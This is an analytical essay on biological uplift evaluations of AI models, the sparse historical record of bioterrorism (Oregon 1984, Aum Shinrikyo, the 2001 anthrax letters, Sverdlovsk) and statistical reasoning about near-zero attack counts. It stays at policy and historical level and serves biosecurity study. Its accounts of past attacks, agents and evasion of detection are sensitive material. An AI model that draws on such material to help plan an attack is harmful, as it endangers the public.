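# Why there are so few observable warning signs of AI-enabled biological weapons, and what partial signals can stand in for them

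## What a biological uplift evaluation claims and what would confirm it

A biological uplift evaluation is a test meant to show how much an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside research groups run their own. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, that laws in New York and California require developers to report theirs publicly, and that several companies have made their safeguards depend on the results. But there are almost no recorded events to compare the scores with, because biological attacks are rare and the people who attempt them hide what they do.

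Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this difficulty in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The company wrote that tests of its 2025 models had clearly shown that they fell well short of meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it had released the most capable of them with tighter restrictions as a precaution. It then conceded that evaluations supply evidence of capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate that such capability would ever be used" to develop weapons. Anthropic can test its own models more freely than any outsider and can see what users ask of them (the report describes five cases of worrying biological work), but it still could not say what its test results implied about the world.

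### Uplift and the ways of testing for it

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system, compared with the same person using other available resources. A model that only repeats what a textbook contains therefore gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that someone with university-level biology may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, yet gain more in absolute terms. The paper therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also treats uplift as a spectrum in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* and doubts that a single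 clear line will mark a dangerous level.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by researchers from the AI Standards Lab and several universities, found that RAND, a research institute, counts any improvement in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI institute uses the term for help to bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. "Little uplift" may therefore refer to different quantities in different documents.

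Evaluators have three main methods. The cheapest is the question set, which measures how often a model's answers match a key that experts wrote. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, written by virologists with doctorates. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025. From these percentages of correct answers, evaluators infer that a model could coach someone through similar problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes how Beam's developer ran the model three times through each of four sets of biology questions, including this one, and used the results, along with other tests, to support a rating of "Limited" for its effect on biological weapons risk.

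In expert red-teaming, specialists act as the adversary and try to get dangerous help from the model. They judge how good its plans are, whether it can tell a promising idea from a poor one, and how useful it would be as an assistant. Evaluators use these judgments to infer what a capable attacker would get from the same model. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such results are sensitive to which experts take part and what resources they have. Red-teaming also usually lacks a comparison group, so a red team can report that a model was helpful but not how much worse the experts would have done without it.

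Trials with human participants provide that comparison. Researchers give some people access to AI models, limit others to the ordinary internet, set both groups the same tasks and attribute the difference in performance to the models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed, the novices with AI scored higher than the experts. However, participants did all the tasks at a computer, and much of the trial consisted of the same question sets that evaluators give directly to models, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial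 shows that people with AI answer such questions far more accurately, but any doubts about what the questions measure also apply to its results.

The comparison is also less clean than in a drug trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists problems such as search engines with built-in AI, which give the control group some of the treatment, and participants using commercial chatbots at home. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, six of them on biology, and grouped the problems they described by the type of validity affected. Internal validity is whether access to AI caused the difference. Construct validity is whether the tasks and conditions represent what the study is meant to examine, and external validity is whether the result carries over to other people and settings. Careful design can do much to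 secure internal validity. For biological weapons, the harder doubts are about construct and external validity, because the tasks are stand-ins and the participants are not attackers.

### Where the tests sit on the attack chain

The attack chain is the sequence of steps from intent to harm, passing through planning, acquisition, laboratory work and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations using a version of this chain that begins with ideation, design and acquisition. The three methods cover the chain unevenly.

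| Step | Question sets | Expert red-teaming | Trials with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | No | No, the experts play a part | No, the participants are recruits |
| Planning and design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acquisition | On paper | On paper | On paper |
| Laboratory work | Troubleshooting questions | Experts judge the advice | Mostly on paper, hands-on in a few costly trials |
| Release | On paper at most | On paper at most | On paper at most |
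| Harm | No | No | No |

Evaluations cover tasks with text output most thoroughly and cover less as the work becomes more physical. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025 saw the same gap. In the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), several stressed that uplift is hard to estimate cleanly when success depends on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing) as well as information.

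### What eight companies had published

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Four of the eight, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released no information on whether they had tested their models. Among the others, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

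These public question sets were saturating. Models had passed the human experts on most of them and were nearing the maximum score, so the results could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ho and Berg could not say with confidence what that meant for risk. Some of the questions resembled a science quiz. Others asked the model to spot errors that the question writers had planted in published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg rated the Virology Capabilities Test well above the rest, and models were not yet near its maximum score, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from any test in that format. They considered a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score "highly ambiguous".

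David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, a remark James Zhang quotes with approval. It conflicts with Ho and Berg's position less than it seems to. Krueger's point holds because a model may score low when testers fail to draw out an ability it has. Ho and Berg's holds because the ability to answer questions, which earns a high score, may never turn into an ability to build anything.

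The remaining evaluations were harder to assess because companies disclosed so little. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, without stating the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects the public but doubt that it explains such omissions. They also find that the tests barely addressed sceptics' two main objections, the need for hands-on skill and for a well-equipped laboratory, although they suspect that sceptics overrate the first. They conclude that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely right to tighten its safeguards because the tests could not rule out the danger.

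The problem with question sets has grown since the June 2025 review. In one newer benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on each of three kinds of task. Hands-on evidence has also begun to appear. In a randomised laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), AI access did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks.

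### Three claims and what would confirm each

People who discuss biological uplift evaluations often confuse the claims that a model knows the material, that it makes a person more capable, and that it raises the rate of attacks. A model can outperform experts on written tests while novices who use such models in a laboratory show no clear gain. Both results can be correct, because the first concerns what the model knows and the second concerns whether it makes people more capable.

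Validating a test means showing that its results predict the real-world outcome the test is about. This requires ground truth, the actual outcomes against which the predictions can be checked. Ground truth is easy to get in some fields, such as medicine. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers compared its output in 2016 with a reference standard supplied by ophthalmologists. Even there, good agreement with the reference does not show that the system works in a clinic, and the paper's general rule is that validity must be shown for each particular claim and use. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a paper on measurement theory, similarly follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in saying that one validates the inference drawn from a score, never the test on its own. The Virology Capabilities Test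 can therefore be valid for one of the three claims and unproven for the other two.

*The model knows the material.* Confirming this requires questions the model cannot have seen in training and an answer key that experts agree on. It does not require an attack or any laboratory work. The main practical limit is that experts now have trouble agreeing on the answers to the hardest questions.

*The model makes a person more able.* Testing this claim requires human participants, because a model's knowledge helps only as far as a user can draw it out. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. The claim would be confirmed if people with AI did better than people without it on tasks, including physical ones, that resemble the real ones closely enough. Researchers can run this comparison with harmless stand-ins, though the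 match will not be exact. Ho and Berg expect errors in both directions. A trial may overstate uplift if the organisers provide a laboratory that an attacker would have to obtain alone, and understate it if it lasts weeks when a determined attacker would persist for longer. Better and more expensive experiments can reduce these errors.

*The model raises the rate of attacks.* A simple way to write the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

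N × a × s

where N is the number of people who might consider an attack, a is the chance that one of them attempts it in that year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Evaluations bear only on s, and only on parts of it, since s depends on getting through every step of the attack chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined person already gets through the planning step eight times in ten. Even perfect advice on planning raises that to ten in ten, which multiplies s by 1.25 at most if the other steps stay as they were. A fourfold gain in accuracy on planning questions would not change this. The error can also run the other way, because AI might increase a, by persuading people who would never have tried that they could succeed, and no test of skill would register it.

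No trial can measure a and N, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to want to commit mass murder. Evidence about them has to come from counts of real attempts and attacks before and after capable models became common, with enough known about each to judge whether AI made a difference. A single attack by someone who had consulted a chatbot would not be enough, since that person might have managed without it. Running more tests does not help either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cautions that several indicators can agree merely because they share a measurement convention, and biological question sets share many such conventions.

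### The comparison with cyber misuse

Evaluators of AI hacking ability face the same three claims, but they have a large advantage because computer intrusions happen all the time and leave records. Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift in cyber operations as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, a definition based on events rather than ability. One of its cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. Using AI agents for nearly all of the work, one affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then collected login credentials for the systems of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

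If a laboratory test suggested that a model could carry out most of an intrusion with little human help, investigators could compare that result with this event, which has victims, a duration and a quantity of stolen data. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic selects notable cases and calls them untypical. Also, nobody observed the same criminals attacking the same companies without AI, so how those attacks would have gone remains an estimate. But intrusions recur often enough for investigators to compare this year's with last year's and revise the estimate.

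Security researchers have had that kind of material for more than a decade. James Zhang describes how they used it to build their standard frameworks. One of these is MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogues attackers' tactics from real incidents and which defenders use to plan realistic tests. He notes that this approach works well for adversaries who have already acted but poorly for those who have not. A biological counterpart would have to start from the record of past biological attacks, which is short and full of gaps.

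## The record of biological attacks and what it leaves out

Three cases dominate the literature on biological attacks by people outside government: the contamination of restaurant food in Oregon in 1984, the failed programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the anthrax letters of 2001. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, an online course text, counts only six commonly cited incidents. It adds that few terrorists have considered biological agents and fewer still have seriously tried to develop them.

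### Oregon, Tokyo and the anthrax letters

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, contaminated salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles with Salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. The cult was in a bitter dispute with its neighbours, and the attackers wanted to make residents too ill to vote in a local election. The plot drew on the commune's members and money but needed nothing like a weapons programme. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a catalogue compiled at the US National Defense University, reports that an estimated 751 people fell ill, about 45 of whom were hospitalised, and that nobody died.

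*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* describes several odd features that investigators noticed at the time. People fell ill in two waves, and most of the illness was linked to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants. The bacteria from each restaurant matched genetically, which suggested a single origin, but the contaminated food differed between restaurants. Public health officials still did not conclude that the outbreak was deliberate. Police tied it to the Rajneeshee cult a year later, after the cult's leader had publicly accused his former aides of crimes, and the first official account did not appear until 1997.

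Aum Shinrikyo had far more people, money and expertise. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s into a cult that expected the apocalypse and eventually decided to hasten it. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological programme the most extensive non-state effort yet uncovered, and the programme's head had studied virology at doctoral level. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on all its weapons of mass destruction. It attempted several biological releases in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1995, but none is known to have harmed anyone.

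The authorities did not notice the releases of 1990. In the summer of 1993, people living near a cult building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell and falling residue. Police took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after March 1995, when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin and came under full investigation. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports tests run from 1999 to 2001 on a sample from the 1993 release. The sample contained anthrax bacteria of a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals, and a search in 1999 found no human cases. Confirming what had happened took at least six years. Sources disagree on the month of the release, which Takahashi and colleagues give as July and *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* gives as June.

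Much of what outsiders now know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned those members in detail about the biological work before that project, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons that had caused casualties. *Anthrax revisited* still describes what police and intelligence services uncovered as a small fragment of the programme.

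In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Twenty-two people contracted anthrax and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of accidents and attacks, treats that conclusion as settled, while Righetti writes only that Ivins "is suspected". If the FBI was right, the attacker had access to a government laboratory and a career's worth of experience, so the case is a poor guide to what an amateur could do.

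This time officials recognised the attack quickly, within about a month of the first mailing, as some of the letters announced what they contained. Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, traced at least four of the envelopes to one sorting centre, which processed them on 18 September and 9 October. Six people who worked there or handled its mail fell ill. Even with the country on alert, investigators could not explain every case. Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues (2003), in *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001*, describe the search that followed the death of a 61-year-old hospital worker. Officials interviewed her contacts, reconstructed her journeys by public transport and took samples at her workplace, but never established where she had inhaled the spores. The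 FBI did not close the wider case until 2010.

The perpetrators' aims explain much of the difference in timing. Whoever sent the letters wanted the recipients to know. The Rajneeshees needed the illness to look ordinary, and Carus finds that virtually all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan works only if nobody suspects an attack. Bombings are easy to recognize as attacks, so a researcher can compile a fair list of them from newspapers, but the same method will miss an unknown share of biological attacks.

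### What the catalogues count

Carus searched open sources for every twentieth-century case in which a terrorist, criminal or covert state operative used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He last revised the study in February 2001, before that autumn's anthrax letters. The study contains between one and 269 cases, depending on how the reader defines "case".

| Kind of case in Carus's study | Number |
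|---|---|
| Allegations he researched | 269 |
| Confirmed cases of any kind | 180 |
| Confirmed cases other than threats and hoaxes | 43 |
| Someone acquired an agent, whether or not they used it | 33 |
| Someone used an agent | 21 |
| A terrorist group used an agent | 5 |
| A terrorist group used an agent and verifiably made people ill | 1 |

Threats and hoaxes make up three quarters of the confirmed cases, so they also largely determine the trend. Carus places 153 of the 180 cases in the 1990s and reads this as an "explosion of interest" among criminals. But anthrax hoaxes had become fashionable by then. Tucker (2000), in *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies, reports that the FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. The 1998 figure alone exceeds the number of threats and hoaxes of all kinds that Carus could confirm for the whole century, so his catalogue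 must be missing many of them. He also included anthrax hoaxes based on one source of any kind, while for everything else he required an official source or two independent unofficial ones.

The definition of an agent matters as much as the definition of an attack. Carus counts both pathogens, which are organisms that cause disease, and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. One of his five terrorist uses, the suspected poisoning of livestock with a plant toxin during Kenya's Mau Mau uprising, would be left off a list confined to pathogens. The other four are the Oregon and Aum cases, use by the Polish resistance in the Second World War (a claim of 200 German deaths remains unconfirmed), and a protest group's dumping of contaminated soil outside a British research establishment, in a form very unlikely to hurt anyone.

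In one of the 16 criminal uses, New Zealand farmers spread a rabbit disease in 1997 to control pests. Carus excludes military use in wars between states, murders by health workers using common medicines, and most cases of people knowingly exposing others to HIV. He cites a count of more than 200 AIDS-related prosecutions by 1991, which is more than all the cases he confirmed.

Other compilers use different criteria. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, includes a release of crop-eating flies in California, which Carus leaves out because he counts insects only when they carry a pathogen. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* includes only pathogens with potential for biological warfare, so it catalogues Aum and the 2001 letters but relegates Oregon, the attack that made the most people ill, to a footnote.

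Righetti cites a 2022 analysis by Tin and colleagues that found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland record of terrorist attacks of every kind. Those attacks killed 9 people and injured 806, and the Oregon outbreak alone would account for most of the injuries. Righetti warns that the database may omit plots that police foiled or the plotters abandoned.

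A separate Maryland database covers the pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as their use. Righetti reports that it contains 130 attempts to obtain biological agents, of which 26 succeeded. Elsewhere in the same report, he writes that it contains 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. He does not explain the tenfold difference, though the lower figure may reflect a narrower filter.

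The apparent difficulty of acquiring an agent also depends on the catalogue. In the Maryland data, 20% of attempts succeeded. In Carus's data, 8 of the 14 terrorist groups that went beyond threats and hoaxes (57%) acquired an agent. Righetti expects 57% to be an overestimate for the attacks that worry him. He keeps about 20% as his estimate, though he names two opposing biases in the Maryland data. That figure could be too high because successes are easier to observe than failed attempts, or too low because many of the plotters may have sought substances that are more closely watched than general biological equipment.

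The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. Early in his research, Carus had found 12 terrorist cases, three of them from the 1990s, and saw no rising trend. By 2001 he had found 27, 19 of them from the 1990s, and he reversed his view. Most of his sources were American, nearly all were in English, and the electronic archives he relied on covered recent American newspapers best. He was virtually certain he had missed uses of biological agents, and warned that even a few more cases could skew the results.

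### How events go missing

A failed release leaves very little evidence. Doctors see no patients, and physical traces soon disappear unless someone takes a sample. Historians know about Aum's 1990 releases because the cult later committed mass murder by other means, then collapsed, and some of its members talked to police. A smaller group that tried once, failed and gave up would leave no such evidence. The catalogues are therefore weakest on failures, which analysts would need to estimate how hard a biological attack is to carry out.

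When a release makes people ill, doctors may mistake it for a natural outbreak, as officials did in Oregon. Carus describes a smaller case in Dallas, where a hospital laboratory technician infected a dozen colleagues through food in 1996. Police investigating the case learned that her boyfriend had suffered similar symptoms a year earlier and that she had apparently falsified his test results. Without the later crime, his illness would have remained in the hospital's files as an ordinary infection.

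Investigators sometimes never learn whether an infection was deliberate. US health officials established that a Florida dentist had infected patients with HIV in the late 1980s but could not determine whether he had done so on purpose, and Carus left the case out of his study. In the case with the longest delay in his study, the Japanese military reportedly tried to infect members of a League of Nations commission in 1932, but the story did not become public until 1994.

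Police and intelligence services also know of plots that they do not publicise. Righetti notes that state and local authorities in the United States have no general duty to report a plot they have stopped. He uses ricin, a plant toxin, to illustrate how many plots may go unreported. Publicly listed ricin incidents in the United States this century come to about 0.3 a year, but some of the specialists he consulted felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use it was above 10 a year, more than 30 times the public figure. The higher number is an impression from interviews that outsiders cannot check, and ricin is a poor proxy for a pathogen that spreads. Still, the estimate concerns the kind of event that officials have reason to keep quiet about. Foreign plots are no easier to count. The account in *Anthrax revisited* of al-Qaida's failed attempt to make an anthrax weapon rests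 largely on what US officials in Afghanistan said in late 2001, after the invasion.

States can hide much more. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* gives the death toll as 66, which other accounts treat as a minimum. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States voiced its suspicions within a year, but the meat story persuaded some Western scientists, and Moscow kept to it until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

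The wider Soviet programme was even better hidden. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Many of its tens of thousands of employees knew only a cover story about vaccines or crop protection, and managers told staff only what their own tasks required. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation, followed in 1992. Righetti cites an estimate of $35 billion for Soviet spending on biological weapons, hundreds of times what Aum spent on all its unconventional weapons. Since a state can hide an effort of that size from many of its own employees, the lack of public evidence that any government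 uses AI for such work is only weak evidence that none does.

Some reported cases also turn out to be false. Carus found that a supposed terrorist attack on Naples's water supply was actually municipal negligence, and that a supposed attack on a town in Iowa seems to have had no basis. The FBI once wrongly accused two men of possessing a biological weapon. Carus could weed out such cases because each had left a public claim to investigate. An attack that nobody suspected leaves no claim, so careful research removes false entries far more reliably than it adds missing ones.

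### Why attacks are rare

Under-counting cannot fully explain why biological attacks are so rare. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No biological attack on the scale they feared has happened. A successful attack of that size would be hard to overlook, even if its origin remained in dispute. Something has kept such attacks from succeeding, and AI could change some of the possible causes more than others.

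Lack of skill is the explanation Righetti finds most often in the literature. Carus also found abundant evidence that some people wanted to kill on a large scale, but judged that they lacked the capability. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research on the Aum cult, drew the same lesson. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch of his study, he says that trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". On this view, AI raises the rate of attacks to the extent that it can supply the skill that attackers lacked. People disagree about how much of that skill is tacit knowledge that a written answer can't convey, and only laboratory trials can settle the dispute.

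Aum's failure supports two different forecasts of how much an AI model would help a similar group. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, because the cult would have faced another obstacle after each one it failed to clear. A model that helped with one would only have moved the cult on to the next. But Bleek also thinks the cult failed as much through bungling as through the inherent difficulty of the work. It had a short attention span and little patience with technical problems. A patient adviser with moderate knowledge might have corrected some of this, and a model would not need to outperform experts to do the same.

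Several policy writers think the skill barrier is already coming down. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that the cost and expertise needed for a biological weapon have been falling sharply for nearly a century and that AI will speed this up. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes the biologist Roger Brent and two co-authors from RAND, who write that the remaining barriers "are falling apart". But Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, object to headlines suggesting that anyone with a chatbot could make sophisticated biological weapons. The CSIS argument also has a difficulty, because if the barriers have been falling for a century while attacks have stayed rare, either the barriers that matter have not fallen much or something other than skill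 is holding attackers back.

Specialists also disagree about how many people already have the skill. Olvera asked two of them how many people in American universities could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over the difficulty of one laboratory step and over whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. If Montague is right, lack of skill could almost entirely explain why attacks are rare, but if Sharkey is right, it explains less than it seems to, because thousands of capable people have chosen not to attack.

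Olvera emphasizes that attackers have easier weapons available. After interviewing biosecurity practitioners with decades of laboratory experience, she came to think that biological weapons are poor weapons as well as hard to make. An attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, or protect his own side without giving the plan away. A gun or a bomb serves almost any purpose better. Aum's history fits this view, since the cult turned to sarin after its biological work had failed. According to Bleek, its leader concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

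If an AI model makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier along with biological attacks, an attacker who compares his options may have no new reason to choose biology. Only a model that helped disproportionately with biology would change the ranking. This argument is convincing for attackers who want control over the result, who are probably the great majority. It is weaker for those who want what only disease offers. The Rajneeshees could not have used a bomb to keep voters at home without revealing that there had been an attack, and someone who hopes to kill indiscriminately would not be deterred by being unable to aim a virus.

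One explanation for the rarity of biological attacks is that few people want to cause mass death. Most terrorists want attention or political concessions more than the largest possible number of deaths. Righetti adds that a contagious disease threatens the attacker's own community, and that al-Qaida and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. COVID-19 does not appear to have made either group more interested. Some groups have wanted mass death, though nobody knows how common that motive is. Carus describes R.I.S.E., whose two founders planned to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again, and Aum had similar ambitions.

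If motive is the main constraint, an AI model that only improves skill has few people to help. Making those few much more capable could still multiply the rate of successful attacks, but from a very low starting point. Motive and skill are also hard to separate. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Some apparent lack of motive may therefore be a sensible judgment that the project would fail, and AI could change that judgment.

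Fewer of these authors openly argue for deterrence, though Bleek's account contains the best evidence for it. When police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992. Fear of being traced also limited where it looked for materials. The cult grew bolder each time it got away with something, and Bleek infers from this that a firm response to early and minor crimes may prevent worse ones. One group that stopped out of fear and started again within two years is weak evidence for a general claim. But if deterrence matters, AI advice on avoiding detection is more worrying than AI advice on biology. Righetti includes such operational help among the three capabilities he thinks companies should watch for. Using a chatbot could also expose a plotter,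 if the company that runs it monitors what users ask.

Under-detection differs from the other explanations because it makes attempts only look rare. Carus argues that some attempts go undetected, as do the specialists who gave Righetti the higher ricin figure. The main effect is to make any future increase harder to interpret. If many attempts already go unseen, better monitoring would raise the count even if AI had changed nothing, and an investigator who found a chatbot transcript in a plotter's files could not tell whether similar plots had been common before chatbots existed.

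Under-detection also supports the explanation that would-be attackers lack skill. If people try ten or thirty times as often as the public record shows, almost all of the unseen attempts must have failed or stopped early, because deaths have remained very low. There would then be more people whom AI could help than the catalogues show, and each would have had a worse chance of success without it. If the catalogues are instead nearly complete, few people try and a fair share of them acquire something. Evaluators would need to know which case is closer to the truth to estimate the effect of a given amount of uplift, but the failed attempts they would need to count are the least likely to be catalogued.

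## What can be learned from a count close to zero

In his annual speech in October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, said the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential to change the stakes on biological weapons. He described this potential as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but the public count of AI-enabled biological attacks was still zero. What can be learned from that zero depends on how many attacks one would have expected by now, and how many of them would have become public.

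### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ events a year, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

and the probability of none is e^(−λt). At a rate of one event every ten years, for example, the chance of a quiet decade is e^(−1), or 37%, so a quiet decade would surprise nobody.

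The Poisson model has worked tolerably well for wars, even though people who plan attacks are not much like decaying atoms. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested a claim by Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the statistics of conflict, that wars between states begin as a Poisson process, and found it largely correct, with a few caveats. In the paper's data, 95 wars began between 1823 and 2003, on average 1.91 years apart, though one gap lasted 18 years. A constant rate would have only about a 1% chance of producing a gap that long in such a series, so it is probably an approximation even for wars.

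Biological attacks fit the model less well because they can cluster. Aum Shinrikyo alone made several releases, and hoaxers imitate one another. An analyst can count a group's whole campaign as one event, but that doesn't correct for imitation among hoaxers. Clustering generally makes a count harder to interpret, so the simple model gives a fairly optimistic picture of what an analyst can learn from it.

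The model also gives a rule of thumb for a count of zero. If n years pass without an attack, the highest yearly rate λ that remains plausible by the usual 95% standard is the one at which there was only a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in that time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Three years without an attack are therefore consistent with any rate up to one attack a year, and thirty years with any rate up to one attack in ten years.

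Doctors call this the rule of three and usually apply it to patients rather than years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, quotes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The figure of 3/n is an upper limit and a poor best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance used in radiology scans, which 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. The paper's own estimate is based on both the 167 patients and a prior judgment that the new agent probably resembles the old one. It puts the risk at 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

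The two calculations use the same data and differ only in their starting assumptions. Winkler and colleagues show that even supposedly neutral assumptions give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which version is used. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore look at the same few quiet years, reason correctly, and still disagree almost as much as before.

More exposure lowers the limit, and some industries can increase their exposure. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they match the American average of roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, conclude that test driving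 alone cannot supply enough evidence. Carmakers can still gather evidence faster by putting more cars on the road, but nobody can make evidence about biological attacks accumulate faster.

### How long a doubling would take to show

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly years without an attack add up as evidence. Suppose that without AI one relevant attack happens every 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year, and that AI may double this to 0.10. The chance of three years without an attack is e^(−0.15) = 0.86 at the lower rate and e^(−0.30) = 0.74 at the higher one. Three such years are therefore only 1.16 times as probable if AI changed nothing as they are if it doubled the rate, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who began by giving the doubling a 50% chance would lower that to 46%.

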